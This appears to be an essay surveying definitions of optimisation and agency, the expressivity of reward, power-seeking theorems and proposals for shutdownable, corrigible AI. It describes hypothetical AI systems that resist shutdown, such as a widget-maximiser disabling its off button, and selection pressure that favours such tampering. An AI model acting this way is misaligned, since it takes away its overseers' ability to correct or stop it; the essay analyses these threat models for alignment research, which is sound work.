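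A pendulum is the traditional counterexample. With some friction, it comes to rest in the same place from any starting point and after any push, but nobody thinks it has a goal. Nagel excluded such cases by requiring that the parts that compensate for each other be independent. A pendulum's position fixes the force that pulls it back, so the two could not have been mismatched. The weather and a furnace's setting could occur in any combination, and it takes a thermostat to bring about the right ones. This distinction is helpful but not clean, because the furnace does depend on the weather while the thermostat is working. The two are independent only if we imagine the thermostat disconnected, so to apply the test we already need to know which part is the controller.

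Critics also raised goals that nothing ever reaches. Rosenblueth and his co-authors treat a goal as a relation to some other object or event, with signals from the goal guiding the behaviour. But a cat waiting at an empty mousehole is plainly hunting, even though no mouse is sending it signals. Flint's definition can partly handle this case, because the cat would catch a mouse from many other starting states, and the room with no mouse is just outside the basin. It can't handle an inventor who spends his life on a perpetual-motion machine. That target has no basin, because no state leads to it, yet it explains most of what he does.

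A more recent account, Barandiaran and Rama's *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, makes failure part of the definition. It treats goals as temporary attractors in how an organism moves and senses. The organism must also start an action in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or change its strategy, and finish in a meaningful way, by registering success, carrying on or giving up coherently. The cat meets these conditions when it eventually walks off, but a pendulum does not. This concept is much narrower and excludes the tree and perhaps many powerful machines.

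### Bottle caps, billiards and heat

Filan's best-known counterexample, which came from Abram Demski, is a cap on a bottle of water. The cap keeps the water in a small region, when it would otherwise probably evaporate or spill. Under a definition that compares outcomes with and without the supposed optimiser, the cap is therefore optimising for water in the bottle. Filan concedes that Yudkowsky avoids this problem, because "a rigid object of a certain shape" describes the cap more simply than calling it an optimiser does. But he is uneasy with this solution because he thinks some systems that pursue an objective imperfectly, in complicated ways that one can predict from their source code, should still count as optimisers.

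A test for optimisation can also miss a real optimiser. Philosophers tell stories in which a woman decides to do something while a hidden device stands ready to make her do it if she hesitates. She could not have done otherwise, yet she seems responsible. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts these stories to describe optimisers that make no difference to how things turn out. One example would be a thermostat with a perfect backup, which controls the room's temperature even though the room would be just as warm without it.

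Flint's definition gets the backup case right, because the whole heating system brings the room to the right temperature from many starting points. It also excludes the bottle cap, because the water starts inside the bottle and stays there, so the target is no smaller than the basin, and nothing tends to bring back a drop that gets out. One commenter on Filan's post imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with its own manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on the bottle. It would stay on through a far wider range of attacks than an ordinary cap, which is the difference Flint's basin is supposed to capture.

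Flint's definition depends on which states are counted as the basin. A critic imagined a bottle in a sealed room, with a cap that lets water molecules in but not out. The bottle does not count as an optimising system if the basin includes only states with all the water already inside, but it does if the basin also includes states with water loose in the room, although the bottle behaves the same way in both cases. The remedy is to define the basin as every state from which the system reaches the target, instead of letting the observer choose. This does not help with another reader's example, an AI whose only goal is to keep a chess set in one position and which abandons that goal once anything has moved. The AI might go to great lengths to protect the board, but it never moves from a larger set of states into a smaller one, as the definition requires.

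The choice of target causes more trouble. Flint says billiard balls have no target because touching one changes where they all stop. But "every ball at rest" could also be the target, since it is a tiny set of states compared with all the ways the balls could be moving. Friction will bring the balls to rest from almost any start, whatever anyone does to them on the way. With that target, the billiard table is an optimising system. So is a hot metal bar whose temperature evens out, and so is a satellite in low orbit if the target is wreckage on the ground. If the satellite has thrusters that hold it in place, air drag is either part of the system or a disturbance to it, depending on which target we chose.

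This makes it harder to dismiss the trick of calling whatever happened the target. Someone who chooses a broad enough target after watching the system can usually find one that passes, although the exact spot where each ball stopped fails, because one nudge shows that the balls have no tendency to go there. People who applied the definition to Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, found that if an empty board counts as an optimising system, so does any finite pattern, and they changed their account to avoid this. Someone can also create a large basin by adding a thousand irrelevant variables to the description, along with a rule that resets them all to zero. The number of possible starting states becomes enormous, but the system still ends up in the same few.

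Flint insists that the states should be physical arrangements of atoms, which creates a difficulty. The laws of mechanics never carry two different arrangements into the same one, so a million possible starts lead to a million different results. When a ball comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl, the differences between its possible starts survive in the slight warmth of the bowl. There are more arrangements with the ball at rest in a warm bowl than with the ball high up in a cool one, so at this level of detail the target is larger than the basin. The definition works only for a coarser description, such as the position of the ball.

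A sealed system that is *ergodic* eventually passes through essentially all the states its energy allows, so it will leave any small target it reaches. Flint suggests setting a time limit or assuming an outside source of power. That seems reasonable, since we describe thermostats without considering the far future of the universe, but it makes optimisation a temporary feature of a system's history.

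Altair's group Dovetail goes through several of these cases in *Defining optimization*. They don't regard choosing the target afterwards as a serious challenge, but they think a good definition has to make clear what is wrong with it. On attractors, they accept a conclusion that many people try to avoid, that a ball rolling into a valley is an optimiser. They consider it a boring one, and think the interesting optimisers are agents. This fits the definition in their *Optimization*, where an optimising system is one that moves up a given ordering of states over time.

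I think this is the right reply for a general theory. Every attempt to exclude the ball by adjusting the sizes of sets also excludes something that belongs, or depends on how the system is described. But it means that we learn very little about how a superintelligence will behave by showing that it is an optimising system in this broad sense. A ball stops at the first barrier, whereas the arguments about danger depend on a system that finds a way around barriers nobody has tried yet. Dovetail calls this difference "trying", but we need a test for it.

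### Agent or device?

In *Agents and Devices* (2018), Orseau, McGill and Legg show how to calculate whether a system is better described as an agent or a device. A *device* is a rule that maps what the system has observed and done to what it does next. An *agent* is a goal together with the assumption that the system acts more or less optimally to achieve it. The observer starts with even odds, finds the probability of the observed behaviour under a weighted mixture of all the devices and under a similar mixture of all the agents, and updates with Bayes' rule. The method resembles Yudkowsky's message-length test but makes the mechanical alternative explicit.

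They tried it on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Each device's next move depends on its last move and the kind of cell in front of it. With 4 possible last moves and 6 kinds of cell, a device needs an instruction for each of 24 situations. Each instruction is one of 4 moves, so there are 4²⁴ possible devices. The agents have only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Both kinds of description allow for occasional mistakes. The table gives minus the natural logarithm of the probability of each path, so a lower number means a better explanation.

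| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The direct route to the magenta balloon favours the agent description over the device description by a factor of about 940. The clumsy route to the blue balloon favours it even more strongly, because that balloon is so hard to reach that even a poor path is good evidence of a goal. The rule "turn when there is a wall in front" predicts the moves of the triangle in the fourth row far better than the goal of avoiding walls does. Random movement fits neither description, and the device description receives a probability of 0.92.

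Whether a system counts as an agent or a device depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. On one path, the triangle headed towards the magenta balloon and then went to the green one instead. Agents that can switch goals scored 30.3 and devices scored 64.5. Lower is better, so the triangle counted as an agent. Agents that keep the same goal throughout scored 92.1, so an observer who considered only those would have classed the triangle as a device. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that agency, on their account, is relative to the observer's background knowledge and to how efficiently the observer can apply each description.

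The analysis by Orseau and colleagues also limits how much evidence of agency any behaviour can provide. Consider an observer with unlimited computing power who weighs devices by the length of the shortest program that produces them. A device that contains a planner and a goal can act exactly like the agent, and its description is longer only by the length of the planner. So however long this observer watches, the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed a fixed bound. The agent description has a large advantage only for observers who can't run every program, which includes all of us. When Orseau and colleagues penalise devices for computing time, everything may start to look like an agent, because the agent's planning time isn't penalised. They suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals to compensate.

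A thermostat is on the "knife edge" between mechanism and agent. "If it is colder than the setting, start heating" is about as short as "keep the temperature close to the setting", so its behaviour doesn't favour either description. The network that proposes moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, is a clearer case. It plays at a high level even without look-ahead search, although it only reacts to the board in a fixed way. Describing it as a mechanism takes a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is very short. By this test it is much more of an agent than the thermostat, although neither deliberates.

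A bottle cap does the same thing in every situation, so there is almost nothing to compress. Kenton and colleagues regard this as a general weakness of the test when a system has only a few possible behaviours. They add that the test might count a rock as an agent if the rock were the perfect size to block a pipe, since it considers only what the system actually does. A tie seems more likely, because "it stays where it is" is as short as any goal the rock could be given. Even a tie would be unsatisfying, though, because it wouldn't rule the rock out as an agent.

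### Would it act differently?

Kenton and colleagues count a system as an agent if it would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm meets this definition because it would set a different price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price, whereas the rock does not because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up on the side it chose only 75 per cent of the time. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with a probability of 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it goes left, the probability is 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to notice, the mouse starts going left. The mouse would also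 change direction if the cheese was still usually on the right but the ice carried the mouse the wrong way three times out of four.

The experimenter can then find out what the mouse is after by cutting connections. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops adapting to the ice, so being on a particular square was only a means. If its choice no longer affects anything, it stops adapting to the cheese as well, which shows that it was adapting for the sake of the consequences. Repeating this for each variable identifies which are decisions and which are the objectives they serve. Unlike Flint's definition, this procedure locates the agent within the system. It also works for the thermostat with a backup, since the experimenter can disconnect the backup.

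Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram of agents, decisions and objectives, given five assumptions. Every agent must respond optimally to every change the experimenter makes, and it must break ties between equally good policies consistently. Only decisions may adapt in the way decisions do. The experimenter must be able to make each variable depend on its causes in any way. Each agent's decisions must form a connected group with its own objectives. These are strong assumptions, and several of them concern agents, so the theorem shows that the procedure correctly sorts a world already made up of ideal agents and ordinary mechanisms, not that whatever passes the test is an agent when the assumptions fail. For example, when a human and a robot share an objective, which breaks the last assumption, the procedure merges them into one agent.

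The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the cheese were missing from the model, the procedure would label the mouse's position as the objective. So the test makes the observer's choices explicit but doesn't remove them.

The bottle cap fails the test because it would be the same piece of plastic even if the neck of the bottle were wider or the water could leak through the sides. The thermostat fails too. If somebody rewired the heater to cool the room, the thermostat would keep switching it on when the room got cold, making the room colder still. But if the designers had known how the heater would work, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, and they argue that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. By the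 same reasoning, the bottle cap and its manufacturer would together count as an agent.

They apply this to machine learning as well. Reinforcement learning adjusts a system's policy to get more reward, and in a different environment it would have produced a different policy. The training process is therefore an agent, but the finished policy generally is not, because it is frozen and will not adapt. On this view, AlphaGo's network is not an agent once training has ended, whereas for Orseau and colleagues it is a model case of one. "It wants to win" is an excellent description of the frozen network if we want to predict a game of Go tomorrow, but it would mislead us if the rules changed overnight. We could have foreseen that failure by using the counterfactual test. Foreseeing such failures matters more for arguments about superintelligence, which concern situations unlike any in training.

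Fixed parameters do not rule out agency, however. Kenton and colleagues classify humans as agents partly because we can tell them that their actions now have different consequences. By the same standard, a system with fixed parameters would pass if it could read a message saying that the heater now cools and act accordingly, because the test requires behaviour to change but does not specify how.

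*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on this causal definition but adds conditions on the system's internals. Its conditions for "functional agency" include the ability to generate actions towards an objective and to represent how actions relate to outcomes. A thermostat has no such representation, so it would fail even if its wiring adapted. This moves some way towards what Filan wanted, a definition that someone could check by reading an algorithm's code. The two behavioural tests require running the system or experimenting on it, and he pointed out that one purpose of a definition is to avoid running dangerous optimisers. In a later review of his own post, he wrote that to the best of his knowledge nobody had developed such a definition.

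## What a target over states leaves out

Yudkowsky's measure and Flint's definition both place a system's target among states of the world. Much of what people care about concerns how a state came about, which such a target leaves out. Suppose Ann promises to return a borrowed ladder to her neighbour on Saturday. She forgets, and her brother happens to return it that afternoon. The ladder is in the neighbour's shed, where it would be if Ann had carried it there, but she has not kept her promise. Ranking histories can separate these two cases, but ranking the places where the ladder might end up can't.

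The fairness of a trial depends on the judge's policy as well as on the history of what happened. The policy includes what the judge would have done with evidence that nobody presented. Suppose two judges hear the same witnesses, read the same documents and convict the same guilty man. The first would have acquitted him on weaker evidence, while the second had made up his mind before the trial began. Only the first trial was fair, though the two transcripts could match word for word.

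The instruction "do not interfere" is also hard to express as a target over states. An election observer is supposed to leave the election alone, whoever wins. If we rewrite her instruction as a target, such as an election with as little interference as possible, the surest way to hit it may be to lock up everyone who looks likely to interfere. But that would break the original instruction, which was about her own conduct.

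Defenders of targets over states can reply that past actions leave records in the present state. Ann remembers whether she carried the ladder, and the neighbour may have seen her. The reply is even stronger at the level of atoms. Under the laws of mechanics, two different arrangements never evolve into the same one, so a complete description of a closed system's end state fixes its whole history. In principle, a ranking of such descriptions can therefore do anything that a ranking of histories can do. In practice, it would have to assign a value to whatever faint pattern of heat and footprints a kept promise leaves behind. Valuing records that people can read is easier but changes the goal, since a system whose target is a logbook that reads "promise kept" has a reason to forge the entry.

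### What rewards can express

Reinforcement learning seems to avoid the problem because its rewards arrive at every step, not just at the end. The field usually assumes the *reward hypothesis*, that maximising the expected sum of such rewards can represent everything we mean by goals and purposes. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) examined this assumption in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by imagining a designer, Alice, who must get a learning agent, Bob, to do a task she has chosen. She can use only a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the current step.

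"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways to define a task for an agent. A person can name a set of acceptable policies, rank policies from better to worse, or rank histories of a given length. The paper proves that, for each of these ways, there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works.

The simplest case has two states and two actions. Abel and colleagues describe the task as taking each action in exactly one state. If we swap the names of the actions in one of the states, the acceptable policies become "always A" and "always B". For example, suppose a driver alternates between two streets and can keep left or right in each. Alice accepts either side, provided the driver keeps to the same side in both.

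Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for keeping left in the first and second streets, and b₁ and b₂ the rewards for keeping right. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, which is less than 1.

| Policy | Total reward for one round trip |
|---|---|
| Always left | a₁ + γa₂ |
| Always right | b₁ + γb₂ |
| Left, then right | a₁ + γb₂ |
| Right, then left | b₁ + γa₂ |

Later round trips repeat these totals with the same discount for every policy, so the policy with the largest total is optimal. The totals of the two consistent policies add up to the same amount as those of the two mixed policies. Suppose both consistent policies are optimal, each with a total of *M*. The mixed policies then have 2*M* between them, and since neither can have more than *M*, each has exactly *M* and is also optimal. Alice can't avoid this by accepting policies that fall just short of optimal, because no choice of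 rewards puts both consistent policies above both mixed ones.

The proof doesn't depend on the driver alternating between the streets. If both consistent policies visit both states, both actions must be optimal in each state, so any combination of them is an optimal policy. If one of the consistent policies never reaches the second state, its action there makes no difference, so a mixed policy does equally well.

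Abel and colleagues tested how often tasks like this arise by sampling 200 sets of acceptable policies at a time in small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Google DeepMind (2021) gives the example of a robot that should go all the way round a grid, either clockwise or anticlockwise.

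Abel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that, if the environment is known, either produces a suitable reward for a task or determines that none exists. They also proved that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments but no single reward that works in both.

### More than one score

The driver's task becomes easy if Alice can use two scores. The first gives +1 for keeping left in the first street and −1 for keeping left in the second. The second score reverses these signs. Alice accepts any policy that gets at least zero on both scores after a round trip. Both consistent policies get zero on each score, while each mixed policy gets −1 on one.

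Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proved more generally that for every set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases, some reward with several dimensions picks out that set. The restriction to deterministic policies matters in the driver's case, because a driver who tosses a coin in each street averages zero on both scores, although she is on the wrong side half the time.

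Alice's two scores are constraints. They set a minimum that a policy must reach, with no extra credit for exceeding it. People ordinarily treat promises and fair procedures more like this than like instructions to "get as much as possible". Abel and colleagues left constrained problems out of their proofs and pointed to Csaba Szepesvári's work on the limits of reward in such problems.

Attitudes to risk raise a similar problem. Suppose a traveller needs $10 for the last ferry, and a smaller sum or any extra money is useless to her. Someone offers her either $4 for certain or an even chance of $10. If she already has $6, she should take the $4, and if she has nothing, she should gamble. No reward can recommend both choices if the description of the state includes only the offer and not the money she already has.

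### Writing the history into the state

The traveller's case suggests an obvious way to repair this: add whatever matters about the past to the description of the present. If the traveller's state includes her purse, an ordinary reward for boarding the ferry is enough. If the driver's state includes the side she used last, Alice can reward her for using it again.

Those additions are small because we know which fact matters. If we don't, we have to keep the whole history, and with two actions at each step there are over a billion possible sequences after thirty steps. A learner that treats each sequence as a separate state will almost never meet the same state twice, so it can't learn from earlier visits. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying rewards without history.

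The second cost is to the theory. Once utilities can depend on whole histories, every possible behaviour maximises one of them. Roko had made this complaint about Legg's alternating program, and Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, gives a construction that works for any policy:

U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise

The policy earns 1 at every step, and any other policy earns less as soon as it does something different. A robot that twitches at random intervals is a perfect maximiser of the utility function that demands exactly those twitches. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not help here, because most of its conditions concern gambles. As Shah points out, in a world without chance they ask only that preferences don't run in a circle, and we can satisfy that by ranking whatever the system did above everything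 else. (Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that such arguments still show a pressure towards having goals.)

The claim that "a superintelligence will maximise a utility function" rules out no behaviour until someone restricts what the function can depend on. Preferences over histories can have content: "Return what you borrow by the agreed day" is a short rule about histories that rules out a great deal of behaviour. Shah's function has no content because writing it down takes as long as listing the behaviour, so it fails Yudkowsky's message-length test. Restricting the function to end states or to short rules about histories gives the model content again. Whether a given system obeys that restriction is a fact about the system that can't be derived from the mathematics.

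### Three times in four

The restriction matters a great deal to instrumental convergence, the main source of predictions about a superintelligence whose goals we don't know. Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom argued that almost any final goal gives a system reasons to keep itself running, protect its goals from change and acquire resources. We can quantify the reason to keep running in a small example.

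Suppose a machine in a hall has a motor and a keypad. If it switches the motor off, it stays in the hall. If it leaves the motor on, it presses a key twice, choosing from three keys each time, and the second press determines which of three other rooms it ends up in. We don't know the machine's goals, so we draw a utility for each of the four end states at random from the same continuous distribution. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest utility, and three of them require the motor to be on, so the machine prefers to leave it on with probability 3/4.

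Suppose instead that we draw a utility for each history, and that the keypad still works with the motor off, although pressing the keys moves nothing. With three keys and two presses, nine histories can follow each choice. The history with the highest utility is now equally likely to follow either choice, so the preference for "on" disappears.

| What the utilities range over | Possibilities after "off" | Possibilities after "on" | Chance of preferring "on" |
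|---|---|---|---|
| End states | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Histories, if the keypad works either way | 9 | 9 | 1/2 |
| Histories, if "off" also disables the keypad | 1 | 9 | 9/10 |

The last row shows that moving to histories doesn't always weaken the prediction. If being off ends the machine's choices, the number of histories grows only if it stays on, so it has even more reason to stay on. The count also depends on how finely the observer describes the world. If the machine could switch off in any of three places, and we counted each as a separate end state, the figure in the first row would fall to a half.

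The argument requires much less than drawing every utility from the same distribution. If any set of four different utilities makes "off" the favourite, swapping the utility of "off" with that of any of the other three end states gives a set that favours "on". Each way of favouring "off" therefore has three counterparts that favour "on".

### The theorems on power

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) turns this kind of swapping argument into a general theory. It compares what an agent can do after each of two actions. If we can relabel the states so that everything available after the first action is also available after the second, then the second action is optimal for at least as many reward functions as the first. For example, a dead agent remains in one state forever. An agent that stays alive can typically also reach a state it can remain in forever,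 and it has many other options.

They define the *power* of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. The reward for being in the state already doesn't count, because the agent no longer has any control over it:

power = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (best achievable total reward − reward for the current state)

The factor in front keeps power from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. Suppose the reward for each state is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. A dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can either stay in a state or move to one other state and stay there, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the agent can visit the second state only every other step, the power is between 1/2 and 2/3.

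The theorems require an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules for moving between them, rewards that depend on states, and an agent that follows an optimal policy. They also require a symmetry between the two sets of possibilities, which Turner and colleagues argue exists in many environments where something can shut the agent down. The agent's patience also matters, because an agent that cares only about the next step has no reason to value the options beyond it. For agents that maximise their average reward over time, the theorems imply a tendency to head towards larger sets of final states.

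These conditions explain the figures for the motor and keypad. When rewards are on end states, the options after "on" include a copy of the options after "off", plus others. If we treat each sequence of key presses as a separate state and the keypad always works, the two sets of options are copies of each other, and the theorem gives neither an advantage.

Turner and colleagues don't claim that a trained system will follow an optimal policy, and they leave the extension from ideal agents to learned ones for later work. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner nevertheless warns against relying on the off switch, because most objectives favour avoiding shutdown and an AI smarter than any human would have considered and prepared for an attempt to use it.

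### From most goals to actual systems

Nobody builds an AI by drawing its utility function at random, but Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends the random draw as a way to represent our ignorance. If we know nothing about an agent's final goals, we have no grounds for thinking that it values one outcome more than another, so we should treat every rearrangement of its utilities as equally probable. We can then work out an agent's tendencies before taking its training into account. Tarsney thinks the danger depends on a further claim, that nobody can be sure before deploying an agent that training has removed those tendencies. He is undecided about how hard that will be.

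He also thinks the existing theorems assume too much. Most of them suppose that the agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, and some suppose a very particular environment, such as one where the agent allocates resources among separate regions. His own version allows any utility function over final outcomes and any finite tree of choices and chance events, though the agent still has to maximise expected utility. He finds that power in this setting is useful for most goals, but that we often can't say which of two options gives more of it.

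Suppose an agent has two options and there are five possible outcomes. The first option lets it pick either of the first two outcomes for certain. The second lets it pick any of the other three, but a third of the time this fails and the agent gets the first outcome. If the agent cares only about obtaining one particular outcome, the second option is better for three of the five possible goals. If it cares only about avoiding one particular outcome, the second option is never better and sometimes worse. We therefore can't predict which option the agent will choose without knowing whether it wants to obtain an outcome or avoid one.

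The difficulty disappears when one option gives control over everything, because an agent that can guarantee any outcome it likes can do at least as well as under any other option, whatever its utilities are. Tarsney therefore concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. People worry most about such agents, but the theory is a much weaker guide to AI systems with modest opportunities.

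Other philosophers are more critical. By Tarsney's account, Dmitri Gallow accepts that some instrumental goals are convergent but doubts that power is one of them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that people who use the term "instrumental convergence" conflate three claims. The weakest is that power would help with a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents will pursue power, and the strongest is that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

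Thorstad uses himself as an example of the first gap. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. At least two of those concerns are about how he gets the money and not just the result. A utility function over bank balances leaves out the concerns that stop him, so we can learn little about agents like him from a theorem about random utilities over end states.

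The usual reply is that an AI may not be like him, since training could easily give it the wrong values. Thorstad answers that slightly wrong values are not enough to make it a threat. A system that valued people drinking green tea a little too much would be misaligned but hardly dangerous. A threatening system would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care about something else so much that it outweighed every other concern. He grants that training produces systems with unintended goals, such as a game-playing agent that collected keys and ignored the chests they opened. But he points out that these examples are far less extreme and often involve very simple systems.

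Thorstad's evidence about more capable systems is weaker. Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that was told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gave everyone tumours to run medical trials. Thorstad put this case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was already far from the best, and it refused on sensible moral grounds. This is good evidence that a language model understands why the plan is wrong. But Turner's thesis distinguishes what an AI knows about our wishes from what its optimisation aims at, and an answer to a hypothetical question mostly tests what the AI knows. Thorstad has a stronger case when he says that the theorems don't supply the missing premise about how much an agent will sacrifice for power.

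### Accepting correction

An AI is *corrigible* if people can switch it off or change its goals, and it neither resists them nor tricks them into doing so. An AI with a target over end states is hard to make corrigible. If it prefers the outcome where it keeps running, it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. If it prefers the outcome where it is off, it has a reason to get someone to switch it off. Making the two outcomes exactly equal in value is a fragile solution, because any small difference between them, such as one extra paperclip, breaks the tie.

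Steven Byrnes, in *Consequentialism and corrigibility*, proposes that an AI can care about other things besides the future. His example is an AI that scores each plan on how well it fits two ideas, "there will ultimately be lots of paperclips" and "the humans will remain in control", and picks a plan that does well on both. The second idea covers the whole course of the plan. If the AI took control from people for a century and then handed it back, the end state might be fine, but the humans would not have remained in control.

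Readers objected that earlier formal work was not limited to end states. In one paper on corrigibility from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the utility function covers an action, an observation and a second action, which is the complete history of the scenario. Byrnes accepted the correction, but thinks the institute's informal arguments still assume an AI that cares purely about the long-term future. A critic also asked him to formalise his proposal and try it in a toy environment. Byrnes replied that nobody knows how to formalise an idea like "going to the football game" either, though people pursue it without difficulty. He says he was rebutting the claim that this line of research is doomed, not offering a finished plan, and he has since become somewhat more sceptical of it.

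The philosopher Elliott Thornley makes a more exact proposal in *The shutdown problem*, which is to train agents to have no preference between any two histories of different lengths, where a history's length is the time until shutdown. They would still have preferences between histories of the same length, so they would have something to work for.

An agent can lack a preference between two options without valuing them equally. Suppose an agent values making 5 widgets before an early shutdown as much as making 50 before a late one. It would then prefer making 6 before the early shutdown to making 50 before the late one, so it would have a reason to cause the early shutdown. An agent with a gap in its preferences would still have no preference between the two options after that small improvement. This second agent violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's first condition, that an agent can compare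 any two options, so it has no ordinary utility function.

Thornley adds a principle he calls *Timestep Dominance*. Roughly, the agent rejects an option if another is at least as good for every possible time of shutdown and better for some. Suppose there is a one-half probability that people will press the button early. If the agent leaves the button alone, it makes 5 widgets before an early shutdown or 50 before a late one. If it disables the button, it makes one fewer in each case, 4 or 49. An ordinary widget-maximiser compares the averages. It expects 27.5 widgets if it leaves the button alone and 49 if it disables the button, because that guarantees a late shutdown, so it disables the button. Thornley's agent compares 4 with 5 and 49 with 50, and leaves the button alone because disabling it is worse in both cases.

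In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) designed a reward function to train part of this behaviour. It discounts rewards to teach the agent to choose randomly between shorter and longer histories while pursuing its goal effectively within each length.

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that gaps in preferences lead an agent to choose strategies that are plainly worse than others available to it. For example, an agent with 6 widgets and an early shutdown might swap them for 50 widgets and a late shutdown, since it has no preference between the two. It might then swap those for 5 widgets and an early shutdown, ending up one widget worse off than when it began. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* replies with theorems meant to show that agents with such gaps need not choose these strategies. One simple way to avoid the loss is to refuse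 anything worse than an option already given up. An agent that does this has to remember what it gave up, so its choices depend on its history as well as its current options.

A commenter under *The shutdown problem* had a more practical worry, that nobody could train an AI to follow Timestep Dominance and that any absolute constraint of this kind would cripple the AI. The commenter was tentative about the second point, and the widget example gives some reason to doubt it, since the agent loses output only when people decide to shut it down.

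The deepest objection is that strong pressure for results will erode such preferences. One of Byrnes's critics suggested that an agent may be useful only to the extent that it has consistent preferences about how the world turns out. If its idea of human control is inconsistent, the part that pursues results could exploit the rest through a series of trades, until only results guided its long-term effects. Byrnes answers that an idea can be vague without being inconsistent. He adds that an AI that cared about human control would reject a plan to stop caring about it, because that plan would score very badly on control.

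This is a reasonable answer to the fear that an AI would deliberately remove its own scruples, but it is less reassuring about the process that produces the AI. Suppose developers test many versions of the widget machine and keep whichever makes the most widgets. A version that disables the button will average 49 widgets, and a version that leaves it alone will average 27.5. The developers will keep the first version, even though the second version's preferences are consistent. Developers can remove the advantage by penalising any version that tampers with the button, but only if they notice the tampering.

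## Why greater capability is expected to bring stronger optimisation

Developers who keep whichever widget machine makes the most widgets will end up with one that pursues widgets hard, even if they never set out to build one. Many people expect the same to happen with AI in general. They think that systems able to do longer and harder tasks will also be stronger optimisers, whatever their developers intend. The argument has four premises:

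1. Long, hard tasks run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. Succeeding anyway requires finding new routes to the same end.
3. Whatever does this reliably behaves as if it wanted the end.
4. Training and competition select systems that succeed at such tasks.

Nate Soares gave a version of this argument in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). People might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. By "wanting", Soares means only this tendency to head back towards an outcome whatever gets in the way. This is close to Flint's definition of an optimising system, and it does not specify what happens inside the machine.

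In 2023, AI systems were bad at large engineering projects and didn't seem to want much. Soares claimed in a post that these were more or less the same fact. In a review of the post, Steven Byrnes observed that people who worry about AI are relieved that language models don't work hard at long-term goals on their own, while investors who hope for an AI that can found a company see this as a problem to solve. If the investors succeed, people who worry about AI will no longer have that reason for relief.

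### Obstacles and new routes

A task can be long and hard without holding many surprises. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, and Yudkowsky discussed the case of mathematics in a 2021 exchange about how hard it is to align AI, or make it pursue what people intend. Ngo suggested that an AI could become far better than humans at proving theorems without having any goals about the world. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a system with a huge store of shallow proof patterns and a deep search might prove a theorem just beyond human reach. He saw science as more dangerous because it involves hypotheses about the real world and usually experiments, which somebody has to plan. An AI that only analysed observations it hadn't helped produce would fall somewhere in between.

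Yudkowsky gave a good reason why following instructions isn't enough once a task involves the real world. Ngo had proposed that a mind might have obedience as its rough goal just as easily as paperclips. In reply, Yudkowsky asked why a book of regulations is so much more unwieldy than a hunter-gatherer. He answered that the world is complicated, so even a simple goal can require complicated behaviour, and anyone who writes down that behaviour in advance needs a rule for everything that might happen.

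Suppose a delivery has twenty stages, five different things can happen at each, and the right response depends on everything that has happened so far. A complete rule book would have to cover 5²⁰ sequences, or about 95 trillion. A courier who rethinks the route after each setback needs only a map and an address. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports a correlation of 0.95 between AI agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability and their scores on a benchmark of software repairs. This is preliminary evidence that adaptability is linked to success, although better models tend to score higher on most tests.

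The premise about wanting is true almost by definition, as Soares acknowledges. But he concludes with a warning that a system that excels at getting round obstacles will treat people who try to shut it down as another obstacle. That requires the system to keep its goal when people want it to stop, which the definition of wanting does not guarantee. Commenters pointed out that a system may propose excellent strategies for getting X, adapt them to every setback, and then do the same for Y as soon as somebody asks for that instead.

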